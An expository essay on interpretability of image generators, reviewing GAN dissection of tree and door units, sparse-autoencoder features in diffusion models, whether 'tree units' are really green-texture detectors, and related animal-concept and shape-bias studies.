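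The check by human raters is therefore important. Bau and colleagues paid workers to describe, in a word or two, what the highlighted patches had in common for each of the 512 units in layer 4 of the living-room generator. Five to nine people described each unit. For 201 units, at least half of the descriptions used the same word, such as "sofa" or "fireplace". The automatic procedure gave 154 of these units a confident label, and 104 of those labels matched the word people had used. Most of the others were close, such as "ottoman" where people had written "sofa". Raters accepted 149 of the 154 labels as accurate, so the low threshold caused few errors among units that people could name. The check does not cover any labels the procedure gave to the other 311 units, which people could not name consistently.

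The procedure also had no confident label for 47 units that people named consistently. One had high values over the white bars at the top and bottom of letterboxed pictures, and the segmentation network has no class for such bars. A generator could similarly have a well-defined variable for something that nobody thought to put on the list.

### Switching units off and on

A unit could match trees perfectly without helping to draw them. It might have high values beside buildings, where trees happen to stand, while other units draw the trees. To test whether the chosen units help draw an object, Bau and colleagues changed their values partway through the computation and let the remaining layers finish the picture. They either set the units to zero (ablation) or set each one to a high constant, its average value where the object appears (insertion). They left all other units at that layer unchanged.

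They summarized the outcome as the average causal effect of a set of units *U* on an object:

$$\delta_{U \to \text{tree}} = \mathbb{E}[s_{\text{tree}}(x_{\text{on}})] - \mathbb{E}[s_{\text{tree}}(x_{\text{off}})]$$

Here $x_{\text{on}}$ is the picture with the units forced on, $x_{\text{off}}$ is the picture with them forced off, and $s_{\text{tree}}$ is 1 at pixels that the segmentation network labels as tree and 0 elsewhere. The average is over pictures and places. To compare rare objects with common ones, they divided the result by the share of pixels that the object normally covers.

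Suppose that trees normally cover 20 percent of the pixels, and compare two invented sets of units:

| Set of units | Tree pixels when forced off | Tree pixels when forced on | Average causal effect |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 8% | 50% | 0.42 |
| B | 19% | 61% | 0.42 |

The two sets have the same average causal effect (2.1 after dividing by 0.20), but switching off set A removes most of the trees, so the generator normally depends on it. Forcing set B on can add trees, but the generator draws nearly all of its ordinary trees without it. The average doesn't show this difference, so anyone judging a claim about tree units should ask for separate figures for switching the units off and forcing them on.

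Since objects usually depend on several units, Bau and colleagues searched for the set of 20 with the greatest effect. There are about 4 × 10³⁵ ways of choosing 20 units from 512, far too many to try. They instead gave every unit a dial $\alpha_u$ between 0 and 1, where 0 leaves the unit alone and 1 forces it completely. The dials started in proportion to each unit's IoU with the object. Gradient descent, which makes many small adjustments in whatever direction lowers a given quantity, then minimized

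$$-\delta_{\alpha \to \text{tree}} + \lambda \lVert \alpha \rVert_2$$

The first term rewards a large causal effect. The second, weighted by $\lambda$, penalizes high dials, which favours a small set. The 20 units with the highest dials after the search form the final set. Each combination of object and generator has its own set, which stays the same for every picture.

### Half of the tree pixels

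The clearest result for trees is in the 2020 paper. Bau and colleagues ranked the units in layer 4 of the church generator by their IoU with trees, rather than using this search, and removed the top 20. Over 10,000 generated images, the number of tree pixels fell by 53.3 percent. The trees were fewer and smaller, but the images looked about as realistic as before. The buildings remained, and walls and windows that trees had hidden were now visible.

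Choosing the units by IoU makes this a better test than choosing them by the search would. The search selects units for their effect on trees, so finding an effect afterwards is not very surprising. Ranking by IoU uses only the correlation, which doesn't guarantee that the top units have any effect.

If all 512 units in the layer contributed equally to trees and their contributions added up, removing 20 of them, or 4 percent, would have removed about 4 percent of the tree pixels. In a separate experiment, Bau and colleagues removed 20 units that they had linked by eye to visual flaws. The Fréchet Inception Distance, which measures how far the statistics of generated images are from those of real photographs, fell from 43.16 to 27.14. As a control, they removed 20 random units, and the distance was 43.17. Removing 20 units does not in itself disturb the pictures much, so the loss of trees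 depends on which units are removed.

After the ablation, the later layers drew the remaining 46.7 percent of the tree pixels from the other 492 units of layer 4. Some of these may be tree units that ranked below the top 20, since removing larger sets leaves fewer trees. Others may represent the surroundings, such as ground beside a wall, and the later layers may have learned to fill such places with foliage. The experiment can't distinguish between these two explanations.

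A similar case is unit 314 of the kitchen generator, which matches parts of windows. Bau and colleagues used the unit's highest value in a picture to predict whether the picture would contain a large window. They tested this on 800 pictures with large windows and 800 without. A simple threshold was right 78.2 percent of the time, compared with 50 percent for guessing. But the generator also drew large windows in pictures where the unit was not active at all, and the researchers suggest that other units can produce windows too.

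The 20 tree units satisfy only part of the 2018 paper's definition of an explicit representation. The generator depends on them heavily to draw trees, but it can still draw many trees without them. Layer 4 seems to have a variable for trees that is spread over more than these 20 units, though nobody has established the full extent of the group.

### How far to trust the measurements

The segmentation network both selects the tree units and counts the tree pixels afterwards, although on average it matches human labels poorly. Its errors need not distort the 53.3 percent figure. If it misses 40 percent of tree pixels both before and after the ablation, the percentage drop is still correct. But the figure would be too high if ablation turned some trees into something odd that a person would still call a tree and the network would not. Realistic-looking pictures make this less likely, and human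 raters could settle the question by marking the trees in a few hundred pictures from before and after the ablation.

Forcing units to fixed values may also put the network in a state it never reaches by itself. Zero is a normal value for a single unit, but twenty tree units may never all be at exactly zero in the middle of what would have been a tree, so training may not have prepared the later layers for that combination. Insertion is riskier because it sets many units to high values at once, regardless of the values of the units around them. When an inserted door fails to appear, the reason may be only that the combination is unfamiliar. A better ablation would replace the units' values with those from a similar place without a tree.

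People can also be misled about what a unit represents. They called one unit in the living-room generator a sofa unit because they saw mostly sofas in the 20 pictures where its values were highest. Across 1,000 pictures, however, the regions above its threshold were mostly ceilings. This was one of the five labels that the raters rejected, and Bau and colleagues attributed all five to people having seen too few pictures. Researchers usually present a unit through the pictures where its values are highest, but the generator uses the unit at all its values, so these pictures are weak evidence of what the unit does most of the time.

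### The case against single units

In *Artificial Neural Nets and the Representation of Human Concepts*, the philosopher Freiesleben (2023) concludes that neural networks probably learn some human concepts, along with others that people don't use. One of his reasons is that engineers can adapt a network trained on one task to another with little new data, which would not work if the network had learned only the quirks of its first dataset. But he doubts the further claim, which many researchers accept, that each human concept is stored in a unit of its own.

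Freiesleben sets two conditions for a part of a network to represent a concept. The part must be active when the network is given instances of the concept (coactivation), and removing or changing the part must remove or change the concept's function in the network (functional role). He compares this to the variable *m* in Newton's law of gravity, which represents mass because a larger *m* makes the predicted pull stronger.

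Freiesleben argues that single units in image classifiers do badly on both conditions. In the original network dissection work on classifiers, even the best examples had an IoU of about 0.3, and a unit counted as matching a concept at 0.04 or above. In the network with the most matches, only a small fraction of units met that threshold, and up to 37 units matched "airplane". A follow-up study found that removing units reduced accuracy on a class by about 8 percent on average. Freiesleben also cites experiments by Leavitt and Morcos, who trained networks to discourage units from specializing in particular classes. The networks did no worse, and some did better, so specialized units are not necessary for good performance.

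His complaint about low scores is partly unfair, because IoU is a harsh measure and the cutoffs can push it very low. The removal results also look different when researchers remove units in groups. In 2020, Bau and colleagues took a classifier that sorts photographs into 365 types of scene and removed the 20 units most important for recognizing each type. Its accuracy at telling that type from all the others fell to 53.0 percent on average, where guessing gives 50 percent. When they removed the other 492 units in the layer, accuracy fell by only 3.6 percentage points on average. For ski resorts, the four most important units matched snow, mountains, houses and trees.

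This shows that a classifier can rely on a few units for one type of scene, but not that removing the tree unit takes away the classifier's ability to recognize trees, which the second condition requires. Freiesleben's main conclusion still holds, since it took 20 units to produce the effect.

The church generator comes closer to meeting his conditions. Its tree units coactivate with trees to a fair degree, and switching them off removes about half of what they are supposed to draw. He calls the work on GANs "a strong step in the right direction" because it manipulates the units and because he expects a network that makes pictures to need a richer set of concepts than one that classifies them. His definition also allows a combination of parts to represent a concept, so a group of 20 or more tree units could qualify even though a single unit does not.

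His argument also doesn't count against the generator having usable information about trees, because a weighted sum of units can meet that standard whether one unit carries all the weight or 200 share it.

### Directions instead of units

A concept might be easy to find in a weighted sum of units but hard to find in any single unit. Suppose a layer has two units, with values (3, 4) where a tree will appear and (4, −3) where a car will appear. The first unit is higher for cars than for trees, so it doesn't look like a tree unit. But the sum 0.6 × (first unit) + 0.8 × (second unit) is 5 for trees and 0 for cars. The next layer computes weighted sums like this one, so it can use the information as easily as if a single unit held it. Such a set of weights is a direction in the space of the layer's values.

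*A Distributional View for Visual Mechanistic Interpretability* (2026) lists three reasons researchers have moved from units to directions. One unit often responds to several unrelated things, the units may not be the natural axes for describing a layer, and looking for one concept per unit assumes that a network has no more concepts than units. Many researchers now work from the hypothesis that a network has far more concepts than units and represents them as nearly perpendicular directions, only a few of which are active at a time.

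Freiesleben reports that when the researchers who developed network dissection rotated a classifier layer's axes, so that each new "unit" was a mixture of old ones, the match with human concepts got worse. At least in classifiers, then, single units seem to match concepts better than random directions do, but not as well as the best directions. The term "unit" has broadened accordingly, and *Evaluating Neuron Explanations* (2025) defines it to include a channel, a direction or a feature of a sparse autoencoder.

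A sparse autoencoder is a small extra network that researchers train to find such directions. It receives the values *h* of one layer at one position and has to rebuild them as a sum of a few vectors from a large dictionary:

$$h \approx b + s_1 f_1 + s_2 f_2 + \dots + s_n f_n, \quad \text{with most } s_i = 0$$

The vectors $f_i$ are the features, *b* is a constant offset, and the coefficient $s_i$ measures how strongly feature *i* is present at that position. Training adjusts the dictionary so that the sums match the real values as closely as possible. Because only a few coefficients may be nonzero, it is efficient for features to correspond to recurring ingredients of pictures. Training uses no labels for these ingredients. Computing $s_i$ at every position gives a map, which researchers can compare with an object's mask as they would a unit's map. They can switch the feature on or off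 at a position by adding or subtracting a multiple of $f_i$ there.

In *One-Step is Enough*, Surkov, Wendler and colleagues (2024), including Bau, applied this to SDXL Turbo, a diffusion model that can turn a text prompt into an image in one to four steps. They describe their interventions as similar to those on the GAN, with features in place of units. They recorded what four blocks of the model computed for 1.5 million prompts, on grids of 16 by 16 positions, and trained an autoencoder for each block. The best autoencoders had 5,120 features, of which 160 could be active at each position.

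To compare features with single units, Surkov and colleagues generated two pictures from the same random noise and almost the same prompt, such as a cute little pig and a cute little bunny. In the computation of the bunny picture, they subtracted the features most characteristic of the bunny and added those most characteristic of the pig. They then measured how well the result matched the pig prompt and how much it differed from the original bunny picture. The added values came from the model's computation of the pig picture, so there is less reason to worry that they were outside the normal range.

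Features did better than single units in eight of nine kinds of edit, including changes of object, colour, material and style, even though each block had ten times as many units to choose from as features. The exception was deleting an object, where a common failure was that the object moved to another part of the picture. Deletion is the edit most like the tree experiment, so anyone repeating that experiment on a modern model with a prompt that asks for a tree may well find that the model draws the tree somewhere else.

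Surkov and colleagues also copied all the values of the source region without dividing them into features, and found that this worked surprisingly well too. Much of what makes an edit succeed is therefore already in the raw values. The autoencoder helps by dividing them into pieces that one can inspect and switch on or off separately.

According to *Concept Acupuncturist* (2026), which uses sparse autoencoders to erase concepts from diffusion models, a concept may correspond to several features even with a sparse autoencoder, particularly if it takes diverse visual forms or has few training examples. Trees are an obvious candidate because they include palms, firs and bare oaks.

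### When a match is also a cause

In a diffusion model, a feature that matches trees might help draw a tree or only detect one in the partly generated image. Tinaz, Fabian and Soltanolkotabi (2025), in *Emergence and Evolution of Interpretable Concepts in Diffusion Models*, found a way to distinguish the two. They trained separate autoencoders for the beginning, middle and end of image generation in Stable Diffusion v1.4, which they ran for 50 steps per image. They linked a feature to an object only if their regions had an IoU above 0.5, ten times the threshold used in 2018.

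They then used the features to predict where each object named in the prompt would be in the finished image. Even at the first step, when the model's input is pure noise and its estimate of the final picture shows nothing recognizable, the features predicted the objects' positions with an average IoU of about 0.26. In one example, the prompt asked for several men walking on dirt with palm trees in the background, and the features roughly located the palms before any were visible. These features must be carrying a plan of the picture, because it contained no palms yet to detect. The model did not have to come up with the palms itself, since the prompt asked for them.

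Tinaz and colleagues next tried to move objects (a bee, a book and a dog) into a chosen quarter of the picture by strengthening the object's features there and suppressing them elsewhere. This worked early in the process, but the changes had to be large, perhaps because some of the model's connections bypass the layer they changed. It failed midway through. In one picture, a teacup in the chosen quarter became a book, while the large book stayed where it was. At the end, the changes affected only small details, even though the features matched the objects' positions better than at any earlier stage.

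Features therefore match trees most closely in the last steps of the process but influence the image most in the first steps. A researcher who examined only the last steps might conclude that the features found there draw the trees, even though changing them would have almost no effect. For diffusion models, a high IoU is not evidence of a causal role without an intervention at the same step.

Xu, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *D-Scope*, draw a similar distinction for diffusion transformers, a newer design. They suggest that what activates a feature and what it does when added are related but separate properties. They chose features by the image patches where the features were most active, then tested how adding each one changed the picture. In 1,000 test cases, such as turning a table into a wooden one, a single feature achieved up to 86 percent of the improvement from a reference direction,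 which they computed by comparing the model's values for the original picture with its values for the desired one. Both results use the strength that scored best in each case. Features that were better at producing the change were not consistently better at preserving the rest of the picture.

The same study shows that an autoencoder can reproduce the model's values almost perfectly and still be of little use for finding concepts. One of the 150 autoencoders trained for the study reproduced 99.97 percent of the variation in those values while using only 1.5 percent of its features. If a search through such an autoencoder's features finds none for trees, the problem may be the autoencoder rather than the image generator.

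The nearest modern equivalent of the tree experiment is a method by Baker (2026), in *ESSI*. It generates pictures of a named object with SDXL Turbo and uses a segmentation network to separate the positions inside the object from those outside. It ranks the features by how much more active they are on this object than on others. It then looks for the smallest set from which a simple classifier can tell inside from outside at least 95 percent as accurately as it could from all the features. The set can contain up to 64 features, so the method does not require an object to have only one.

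The method uses the same features to remove the object and to insert it elsewhere. Baker knows of no earlier work on diffusion models that started with a named concept and measured both. To set the strength of suppression, the method trains a second classifier on all of the layer's values and increases the suppression until that classifier misses the object in at least 95 percent of the places where it previously detected it. This check is stricter than setting the features to zero because the second classifier can also detect traces of the object outside the chosen set. Later blocks and the text prompt can still bring the object back, so the final measurement has to be on finished pictures. Baker calls the scores for removal and insertion "decent".

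*EraseSAE* (2026) extends sparse autoencoders to video, using them to remove concepts from text-to-video models, and reports finding no earlier work that had done so. Suppression has to follow an object as it moves, so the method computes a new mask at each step of the process and limits the change to the places and moments where the concept is active.

Baker compares the inside of an object with the outside in the same picture, so that a feature for the overall style or setting isn't mistaken for a feature for the object. This helps less with trees, because the area inside a tree's outline is usually also the area covered in leaves, and a feature for leafy texture could still be mistaken for a feature for trees.

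## Telling trees apart from green texture

Readers of *Alignment By Default* raised this problem about the church generator. The essay presents a picture from Bau and colleagues as a neat example of a network with a simple variable for trees. One commenter pointed out that the grass looks "pretty brown" in the version with few trees, so the network may recognize only green things. In the replies, Donald Hobson asked whether the chosen unit encodes "tree" or "green thing".

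The essay is about whether an AI system could learn human values as readily as a network learns trees. The concern in the comment is that it would learn a proxy, a simpler property that correlates with the real one in the training data. Smiles often correlate with human values, but a system that maximized smiles would not be doing what people want. Freiesleben gives the example of a classifier that distinguishes huskies from wolves by the snow in the background. He also cites the philosopher Florian Boge, who argues that networks learn "functional concept proxies" rather than concepts. These proxies function like concepts in some contexts without capturing their meaning. A unit that responds to green would be a good proxy for trees in summer photographs of churches.

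### The brown grass

The grass might turn brown for several reasons. The units may stand for green, so switching them off takes the green out of the lawn as well. Or they may stand for trees, and the later layers may have learned that leafy trees and green lawns occur in the same months, so they draw a winter lawn once the leaves are gone. The brown patch might also be bare ground that a tree used to cover. We can't tell from a single picture which explanation is right.

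The published results don't distinguish trees from green texture either. In 2020, Bau and colleagues wrote that after they removed the tree units "other objects such as buildings are unchanged". This seems to contradict what the comment reports, but they give no figure for grass. Even a count of grass pixels would not settle the matter, because grass that turned from green to brown would still count as grass. Their analysis also assigned colour names to pixels, so someone could use the same tools to check how much of the grass is green before and after the tree units are removed.

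The way they chose the units doesn't exclude green units, because they ranked the units of layer 4 by how well each one matched trees without requiring that trees be its best match. Such networks do have colour units in their middle layers, such as the six in layer 5 of the kitchen generator that matched a colour better than any object, part or material.

A unit that detects green could pass as a tree unit even if trees had to be its best match. Suppose trees cover 20 percent of all pixels, lawns and ivy cover another 10 percent, and all of these pixels but no others are green. The unit exceeds its threshold on 1 percent of all pixels, all of them green. Its values are highest in large masses of green, so 80 percent of the pixels above the threshold are on trees. Its IoU is 1/30, or 0.033, with green and 0.8/20.2, or 0.040, with trees, so network dissection would label it a tree unit.

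John Wentworth, who wrote the essay, replied that this generator had learned from a discriminator, which should be quite capable of exploiting such a crude concept of a tree. He is right about the generator as a whole. If it could not distinguish trees from lawns, it would put grass in the treetops, the discriminator would learn to detect this, and further training would correct it. But the discriminator receives only finished pictures, so it doesn't push any particular unit to represent trees. Suppose some units in layer 4 represent green and others represent anything that rises above the ground. The later layers could draw foliage where both kinds are active, and lawn where only the green units are. The trees would look perfect even though no unit represented trees, and switching off the green units would remove the trees and turn the grass brown.

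Hobson made much the same reply. His question was about the unit the researchers had picked. He granted that a network that produces good pictures must have the concept of a tree somewhere, but said it might be hidden in a complicated and indirect way. Wentworth agreed that this was plausible, so both accepted that good pictures don't show that the concept has a simple form inside the network.

Hobson may have conceded too much. To draw good pictures, the network needs enough information to draw each tree, but it doesn't have to treat trees as one class. It could draw firs with one set of units and oaks with an unrelated set. But Hobson was talking about a single unit, while Bau and colleagues removed groups of units, and a group can represent trees even if none of its units does. Units for tall things in general can't make up much of the group, because removing it didn't shrink the towers.

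### A test with four groups

To tell whether a unit responds to trees or to green texture, researchers need places in the pictures where one appears without the other. The table gives invented figures for three kinds of unit. Each figure is the share of places of a given type where the unit is above its threshold.

| What the generator draws there | Unit for trees | Unit for green | Unit for leafy trees |
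|---|---|---|---|
| Green tree | 90% | 90% | 90% |
| Bare or autumn tree | 80% | 10% | 10% |
| Green thing that is not a tree | 10% | 85% | 10% |
| Neither | 5% | 5% | 5% |

In an ordinary sample of pictures, these units would be hard to tell apart. Suppose that out of every 100 places, 18 are green trees, 2 are bare or autumn trees, 8 are other green things and 72 are neither trees nor green. The IoU with trees is then 0.73 for the tree unit, 0.67 for the leafy-tree unit and 0.54 for the green unit. All three are more than ten times the threshold that Bau and colleagues used in 2018. The difference is obvious in the middle two rows of the table, but those rows cover only a tenth of the places.

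To run the test on the church generator, researchers would generate several thousand pictures and have people mark places of each sort. People are better for this than the segmentation network, which may well miss bare trees. The researchers would then look up the units' values at those places from before the generator produced each picture. They should check each unit separately and all 20 as a group, for example by adding up their values.

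It would help to divide the green things further, by separating churches whose copper roofs have turned green from churches with ivy on their walls. A unit that activates strongly for ivy but not for copper probably stands for leafy texture, while one that activates strongly for both probably stands for the colour.

The researchers should also switch the units off and measure the effect on each group. If the units stand for trees, bare trees should shrink about as much as green ones, and ivy should stay. To investigate the brown lawn, they could use Bau and colleagues' method of switching units off in a chosen part of the picture, and apply it only to a stretch of lawn with no tree nearby. If that stretch turns brown, the units contribute to its green. If it stays green but turns brown when the trees elsewhere disappear, the seasonal explanation becomes much more likely.

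Nobody appears to have published this test for the church generator. In the nearest result from the 2018 paper, Bau and colleagues switched off the window units in several indoor generators, and some of the windows turned into paintings. Paintings look much like windows, so if the units stood for bright rectangles, switching them off should have removed the paintings too. This suggests that the units represented something more specific than the look that windows and paintings share. However, this was observed in only a few pictures, and there is no corresponding report of trees turning into hedges.

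### What pigeons learned about trees

In the same discussion, Wentworth mentions a quick way to check whether people share a category. Someone sees five pictures of trees, then five more pictures, only some of which show trees, and says which of the new ones belong with the first set. People and pigeons rarely have trouble with this.

Herrnstein, Loveland and Cable reported the classic experiment in *Natural Concepts in Pigeons* (1976). Their pigeons saw 80 slides in a session, half of which showed trees or parts of trees. Pecking during a tree slide sometimes produced food, and pecking during the others never did. To score a bird, the researchers ranked the slides by how fast it pecked and calculated

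$$\rho = \frac{\text{pairs in which the tree slide ranks above the treeless one}}{\text{all pairs of a tree slide and a treeless one}}$$

With 40 slides of each kind, there are 1,600 pairs. A bird that pecks at random scores about 0.5, and one that always pecks faster at slides with trees scores 1. The birds learned to tell the two kinds apart well, and they did about as well on slides they had never seen.

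The slides covered much of the four-group test. Some of the trees were not green or had no leaves, and the treeless slides included a stalk of celery and a vine on a wall. Herrnstein and colleagues concluded that a tree did not have to be green, leafy, woody or branching for the pigeons to recognize it, and that a picture without a tree could have any of these features. They could not list features common to all the trees the birds recognized.

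This is good evidence that pigeons don't rely on any single proxy, but it leaves other explanations open. A bird might add up many weak signs, such as green, fine texture and branching lines, without needing any one of them. It might also remember the training slides and peck at whatever resembles the ones that went with food, as in the exemplar theory. Pigeons have the memory for this, since Vaughan and Greene showed in 1984 that they could learn which of 320 photographs went with food even when the assignment was arbitrary.

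In 1980, John Cerella gave another reason to doubt that pigeons recognize whole objects. He trained pigeons to peck at drawings of the cartoon character Charlie Brown, then cut the figure into pieces and rearranged them, and the birds kept pecking. They seem to have relied on the parts and little on how they fitted together. A pigeon that recognized trees this way might accept a heap of branches and leaves as a tree.

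D'Amato and Van Sant trained capuchin monkeys to distinguish slides with people from slides without (*The Person Concept in Monkeys*, 1988), and the monkeys also did very well on new slides. But many of the slides they mistook for slides with people contained patches of red, such as a piece of watermelon or an animal carrying a dead flamingo. Slides with people also tended to contain reddish patches, so the monkeys had at least partly learned to use red patches as a proxy for people, which was not apparent from their high scores alone.

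Anyone with access to the church generator can easily do the same thing by collecting the places where the tree units were high but no tree appeared, and looking at what is there. If it is mostly lawn and ivy, Hobson was right. The pictures where a unit is highest are less useful for this because they are likely to show green trees, where a tree unit and a green unit would both be high.

Some psychologists thought that no sorting experiment could show that an animal has a concept. Stephen Lea argued in 1984 that if an animal has a concept, what it learns about some members of a class should carry over to the others, which is close to what Millikan requires. Vaughan tested this in 1988 by dividing 40 photographs of trees at random into two sets of 20. He paired only one set with food at a time and repeatedly switched which one. After many switches, the pigeons needed to see only the first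 few slides following a new switch to change how they responded to the rest. They were treating each set as a class even though no common visual feature distinguished it from the other. This shows that pigeons can connect things that don't look alike, but not that they had done so in the 1976 experiment with trees.

### Shape against texture

Researchers can also create pictures in which two signs of an object disagree. Geirhos and colleagues did this for image classifiers in *ImageNet-Trained CNNs Are Biased Towards Texture* (2018). They used a technique called style transfer to keep the outlines of one photograph while replacing its surfaces with those of another, which gave them, for example, a cat with the skin of an elephant. They then asked people and networks to name what they saw and calculated the shape bias:

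$$\text{shape bias} = \frac{\text{answers that match the shape}}{\text{answers that match the shape or the texture}}$$

People chose the shape in about 96 percent of these answers, compared with 22 percent for ResNet-50, a standard classifier, and 17 percent for VGG-16. The classifier that Bau and colleagues dissected was also a VGG-16, but it was trained on photographs of scenes. When Geirhos and colleagues retrained ResNet-50 on pictures with randomly replaced textures, it chose the shape in 81 percent of answers, so the preference for texture depends heavily on the training data.

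This makes it more plausible that a network would use leafy texture to represent trees. But a classifier only needs features that distinguish its classes, whereas a generator also has to put the texture in the right place. Bau and colleagues used stylized pictures in 2020 to test whether units are sensitive to texture or shape, but they mention this only for their classifier. The same test wouldn't work in that form on the church generator, because it doesn't take pictures as input.

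In *Intriguing Properties of Generative Classifiers* (2023), Jaini, Clark and Geirhos turned image generators that take prompts into classifiers. With a diffusion model, they added noise to a picture and had the model remove it once for each candidate label, using a prompt such as "a photo of a cat". The label that led to the smallest error was the model's answer. Imagen and Stable Diffusion had shape biases, or tendencies to classify by shape rather than texture, of 99 and 93 percent, about as high as people's.

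The noise may explain part of this result. It destroys fine texture before it destroys large outlines, so a model that learns from noisy pictures has to rely more on outlines. When Jaini and colleagues trained ResNet-50 with similar noise, its shape bias rose from 21 to 78 percent. But a model can have a high shape bias without noise. They also tested Parti, which builds pictures piece by piece without removing noise, and it reached 92 percent.

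Later measurements cast doubt on whether the figures are fixed properties of a model. In *Are Vision Language Models Texture or Shape Biased and Can We Steer Them?*, Gavrikov and colleagues (2024) moved the shape bias of models that answer questions about pictures from 49 to 72 percent by changing only the prompt. In *ImageNet-Trained CNNs Are Not Biased Towards Texture*, Burgert and colleagues (2025) criticized the cue-conflict method, which makes two signs compete. They instead suppressed shape, texture or colour and measured how much worse the classifiers became. They found that the older classifiers rely mainly on local shape, such as the outline of an ear, and not on texture, while models for satellite and aerial images rely more on texture.

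The formula also leaves out every answer that matches neither the shape nor the texture. A model that names the shape in 20 of 100 pictures, the texture in 5 and something else in 75 has a shape bias of 80 percent, although it has failed on most of the pictures.

None of the 16 classes in the original experiment was a tree, and the method is hard to apply to trees. Their outlines vary enormously, and bark and foliage are part of what makes something look like a tree. Someone who sees the outline of an oak filled with brick might reasonably call it a wall painting. Relying on texture is therefore not in itself a sign that a network lacks the concept of a tree, but it becomes one if the network doesn't distinguish a tree from an ivy-covered wall or doesn't recognize a bare tree as a tree.

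### Two networks that draw the same skull

Wentworth assumed that a network that draws trees well enough to pass a discriminator will have a good internal variable for trees. Kumar, Clune and colleagues (2025) challenge this sort of assumption in *Questioning Representational Optimism in Deep Learning* with two networks that draw the same picture but are organized very differently inside.

The networks are much simpler than a GAN. Each takes a pixel's position and its distance from the centre and returns that pixel's colour, so each network produces a single picture. Every neuron also has a value at every pixel, so you can display each neuron's values as a picture and see how the network builds up the result.

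The first network comes from Picbreeder, a website where people bred pictures. A user saw 15 pictures and chose one or more as parents, and the program produced variations by changing the underlying networks. Users didn't need to aim for a particular picture, and one line of descent led to a skull. Kumar and colleagues then took a network with the same layout, gave it random weights and trained it to reproduce the skull pixel by pixel, using stochastic gradient descent, the usual training method. The skull it produced looks identical to the original.

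Inside the bred network, the skull is symmetric from an early layer, and separate neurons correspond to features such as the eyes and mouth. In the trained network, the symmetry appears only at the output, after 12 layers of irregular patterns. The researchers also changed one weight at a time. Some changes to the bred network opened the mouth or made an eye wink, and the result still looked like a skull, while changes to the trained network distorted the whole picture. Kumar and colleagues say the bred network "does know" that the skull is symmetric, because it stores the pattern mainly once and uses it for both sides.

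"Questioning Representational Optimism in Deep Learning" calls the trained network's organization a fractured entangled representation. Fractured means that the network handles one thing by separate, redundant means, and entangled means that changing one thing disturbs others that should be independent. The paper's hypothesis is that ordinary training tends to produce this in large models too. One of its illustrations is an image generator in which the neurons that change a person's hair colour also change the foliage in the background.

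If the hypothesis holds for the church generator, Hobson's question has more possible answers than "tree" and "green thing". The units may draw trees and also affect the colour of the lawn for no good reason, without representing green. A fractured network might also have one set of units for leafy trees and an unrelated set for bare ones. The first set would produce the pattern in the last column of the table, and someone who tested only that set might conclude that the network represents bare trees as something else, when it actually draws them with the second set.

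The skulls show that Wentworth's reply is not enough. The trained network had to match every pixel, which is a stricter demand than any discriminator makes, and its internal representations were still disorganized. But representing symmetry is of little use to a network that only has to draw one skull. The church generator has to turn any 512 random numbers into a plausible church, and reusing one way of drawing trees should help with that. Kumar and colleagues raise the same possibility when they ask what would happen if a network had to draw two skulls, or eight, or trillions, but they leave the answer to future experiments.

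Their evidence from a large image model is thin. In 2025, they asked GPT-4o to draw a man with an extra thumb on one hand, then an ape with the same. It succeeded every time with the man and failed every time with the ape. They take this as a hint that the model has two separate procedures for drawing hands. The model might instead have seen too few pictures of ape hands to draw them reliably in any unusual pose.

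A more technical objection is that the trained network may look disorganized only because the researchers examined single neurons instead of weighted sums of them. Kumar and colleagues answer that they also looked at other combinations of neurons, and that changing the weights in random directions still preserved the bred network's skull far better than the trained network's. The second check is stronger because it doesn't depend on how one describes the neurons. But it involves changes to weights, whereas Bau and colleagues changed the values of units and left the weights alone. Kumar and colleagues acknowledge that GANs often have directions in the space of unit values that change the picture in meaningful ways. The buildings stay when the tree units are off, which is evidence that trees and buildings, at least, are not badly entangled.

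In *Compositionality Emerges in a Narrow Depth-Connectivity Regime*, Do, Shah and colleagues (2026) investigated whether gradient descent is really the cause. They trained networks on the Picbreeder pictures and repeatedly removed neurons that duplicated others in the same layer. In one case this reduced 5,477 weights to 343, and the remaining neurons were visibly more symmetric. To score a network, they changed each weight slightly and asked a vision-language model whether the picture still showed, say, a skull. Their method scored above zero on every picture, while three standard ways of removing weights always scored zero. It worked best at a particular number of layers, which varied by picture. So gradient descent can produce a partly orderly network, but apparently only under favourable conditions.

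*In Search of the Ingredients of Open-Endedness* (2026) kept the breeding but replaced the human users with vision-language models. Most small changes to the resulting skull network produced images that still looked like a skull, but the network's weights did not correspond to features such as the mouth or eyes. Breeding without a fixed target may therefore explain some of the order in the original skull, and the human users' taste may explain some of the rest.

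The most direct reply is *Are UFOs Real?* (Sheppard, Albalak and colleagues, 2026), two of whose authors helped propose the original hypothesis. The group trained one network to draw a picture and a second to compress the first network's internal values. They also trained the first network to keep those values easy to compress. Gradient descent then produced a butterfly network with much more regular insides and nearly the same output. The group concludes that open-ended breeding may not be necessary. The butterfly network's regularity is not very surprising, since the method rewards it. The independent evidence comes from division in modular arithmetic, where numbers wrap around like the hours on a clock. There the method reduced the training needed to generalize to new problems by a factor of about 12.

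Much of this work still depends on pictures from a single website, Picbreeder. *Unified Factored Representations Resist Catastrophic Forgetting* (2026) also takes its examples of well-organized networks from there. Measuring the fracture directly in the church generator would be more informative. Researchers could list the 20 units that best match green trees and the 20 that best match bare ones, then count how many are on both lists. If the lists were unrelated, they would share about 0.8 units by chance (20 × 20 / 512). An overlap of 15 would suggest that the generator draws both kinds of tree largely by the same means.

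## Testing where the model will and will not put things

A generator could draw green trees and bare ones with the same units and still have no information about where trees belong. Trees have contextual propensities, meaning things that tend to go with them. They stand in soil, often beside a path or a wall, and they hide what is behind them. To test whether the church generator has learned anything like this, Bau and colleagues forced the units for doors on in different places and recorded where a door appeared.

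### Doors on walls, in trees and in the sky

In 2020, Bau and colleagues took the 20 units of layer 4 that best matched doors and forced them on at every position of the layer's 8 by 8 map in 10,000 generated pictures. They used a segmentation network to count the new door pixels, then sorted the counts by what had been at each spot before. Doors appeared readily on buildings, most of all over windows, and almost never in trees or sky.

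The same intervention produced different doors. In the 2018 paper, Bau and colleagues show doors added to five buildings, each with a size, material and orientation that suit its wall. Where a building already had a door, that door sometimes grew instead. A stored template of one door would have looked the same on every wall, so the 20 units seem to determine that there will be a door, while the values around them determine what it looks like. The 2018 experiment chose its units by causal search instead of by IoU and forced them to a different value, but the pattern was the same, so it doesn't depend on those choices.

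The preference for windows is harder to interpret. Bau and colleagues call a window a plausible place for a door, but many church windows are high up, where a door would make no sense. Windows may instead need the least change, since they are already upright openings in a wall. Sorting the counts by height would help to separate the two explanations, because only the first gives a reason to expect more doors at ground level.

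The count for the sky may also be too low. According to *Stranger Things* (2026), which studies objects that appear without their usual neighbours, it is well documented that older recognition models use an object's surroundings as a shortcut. A segmentation network that does this might fail to label a door in the sky as a door.

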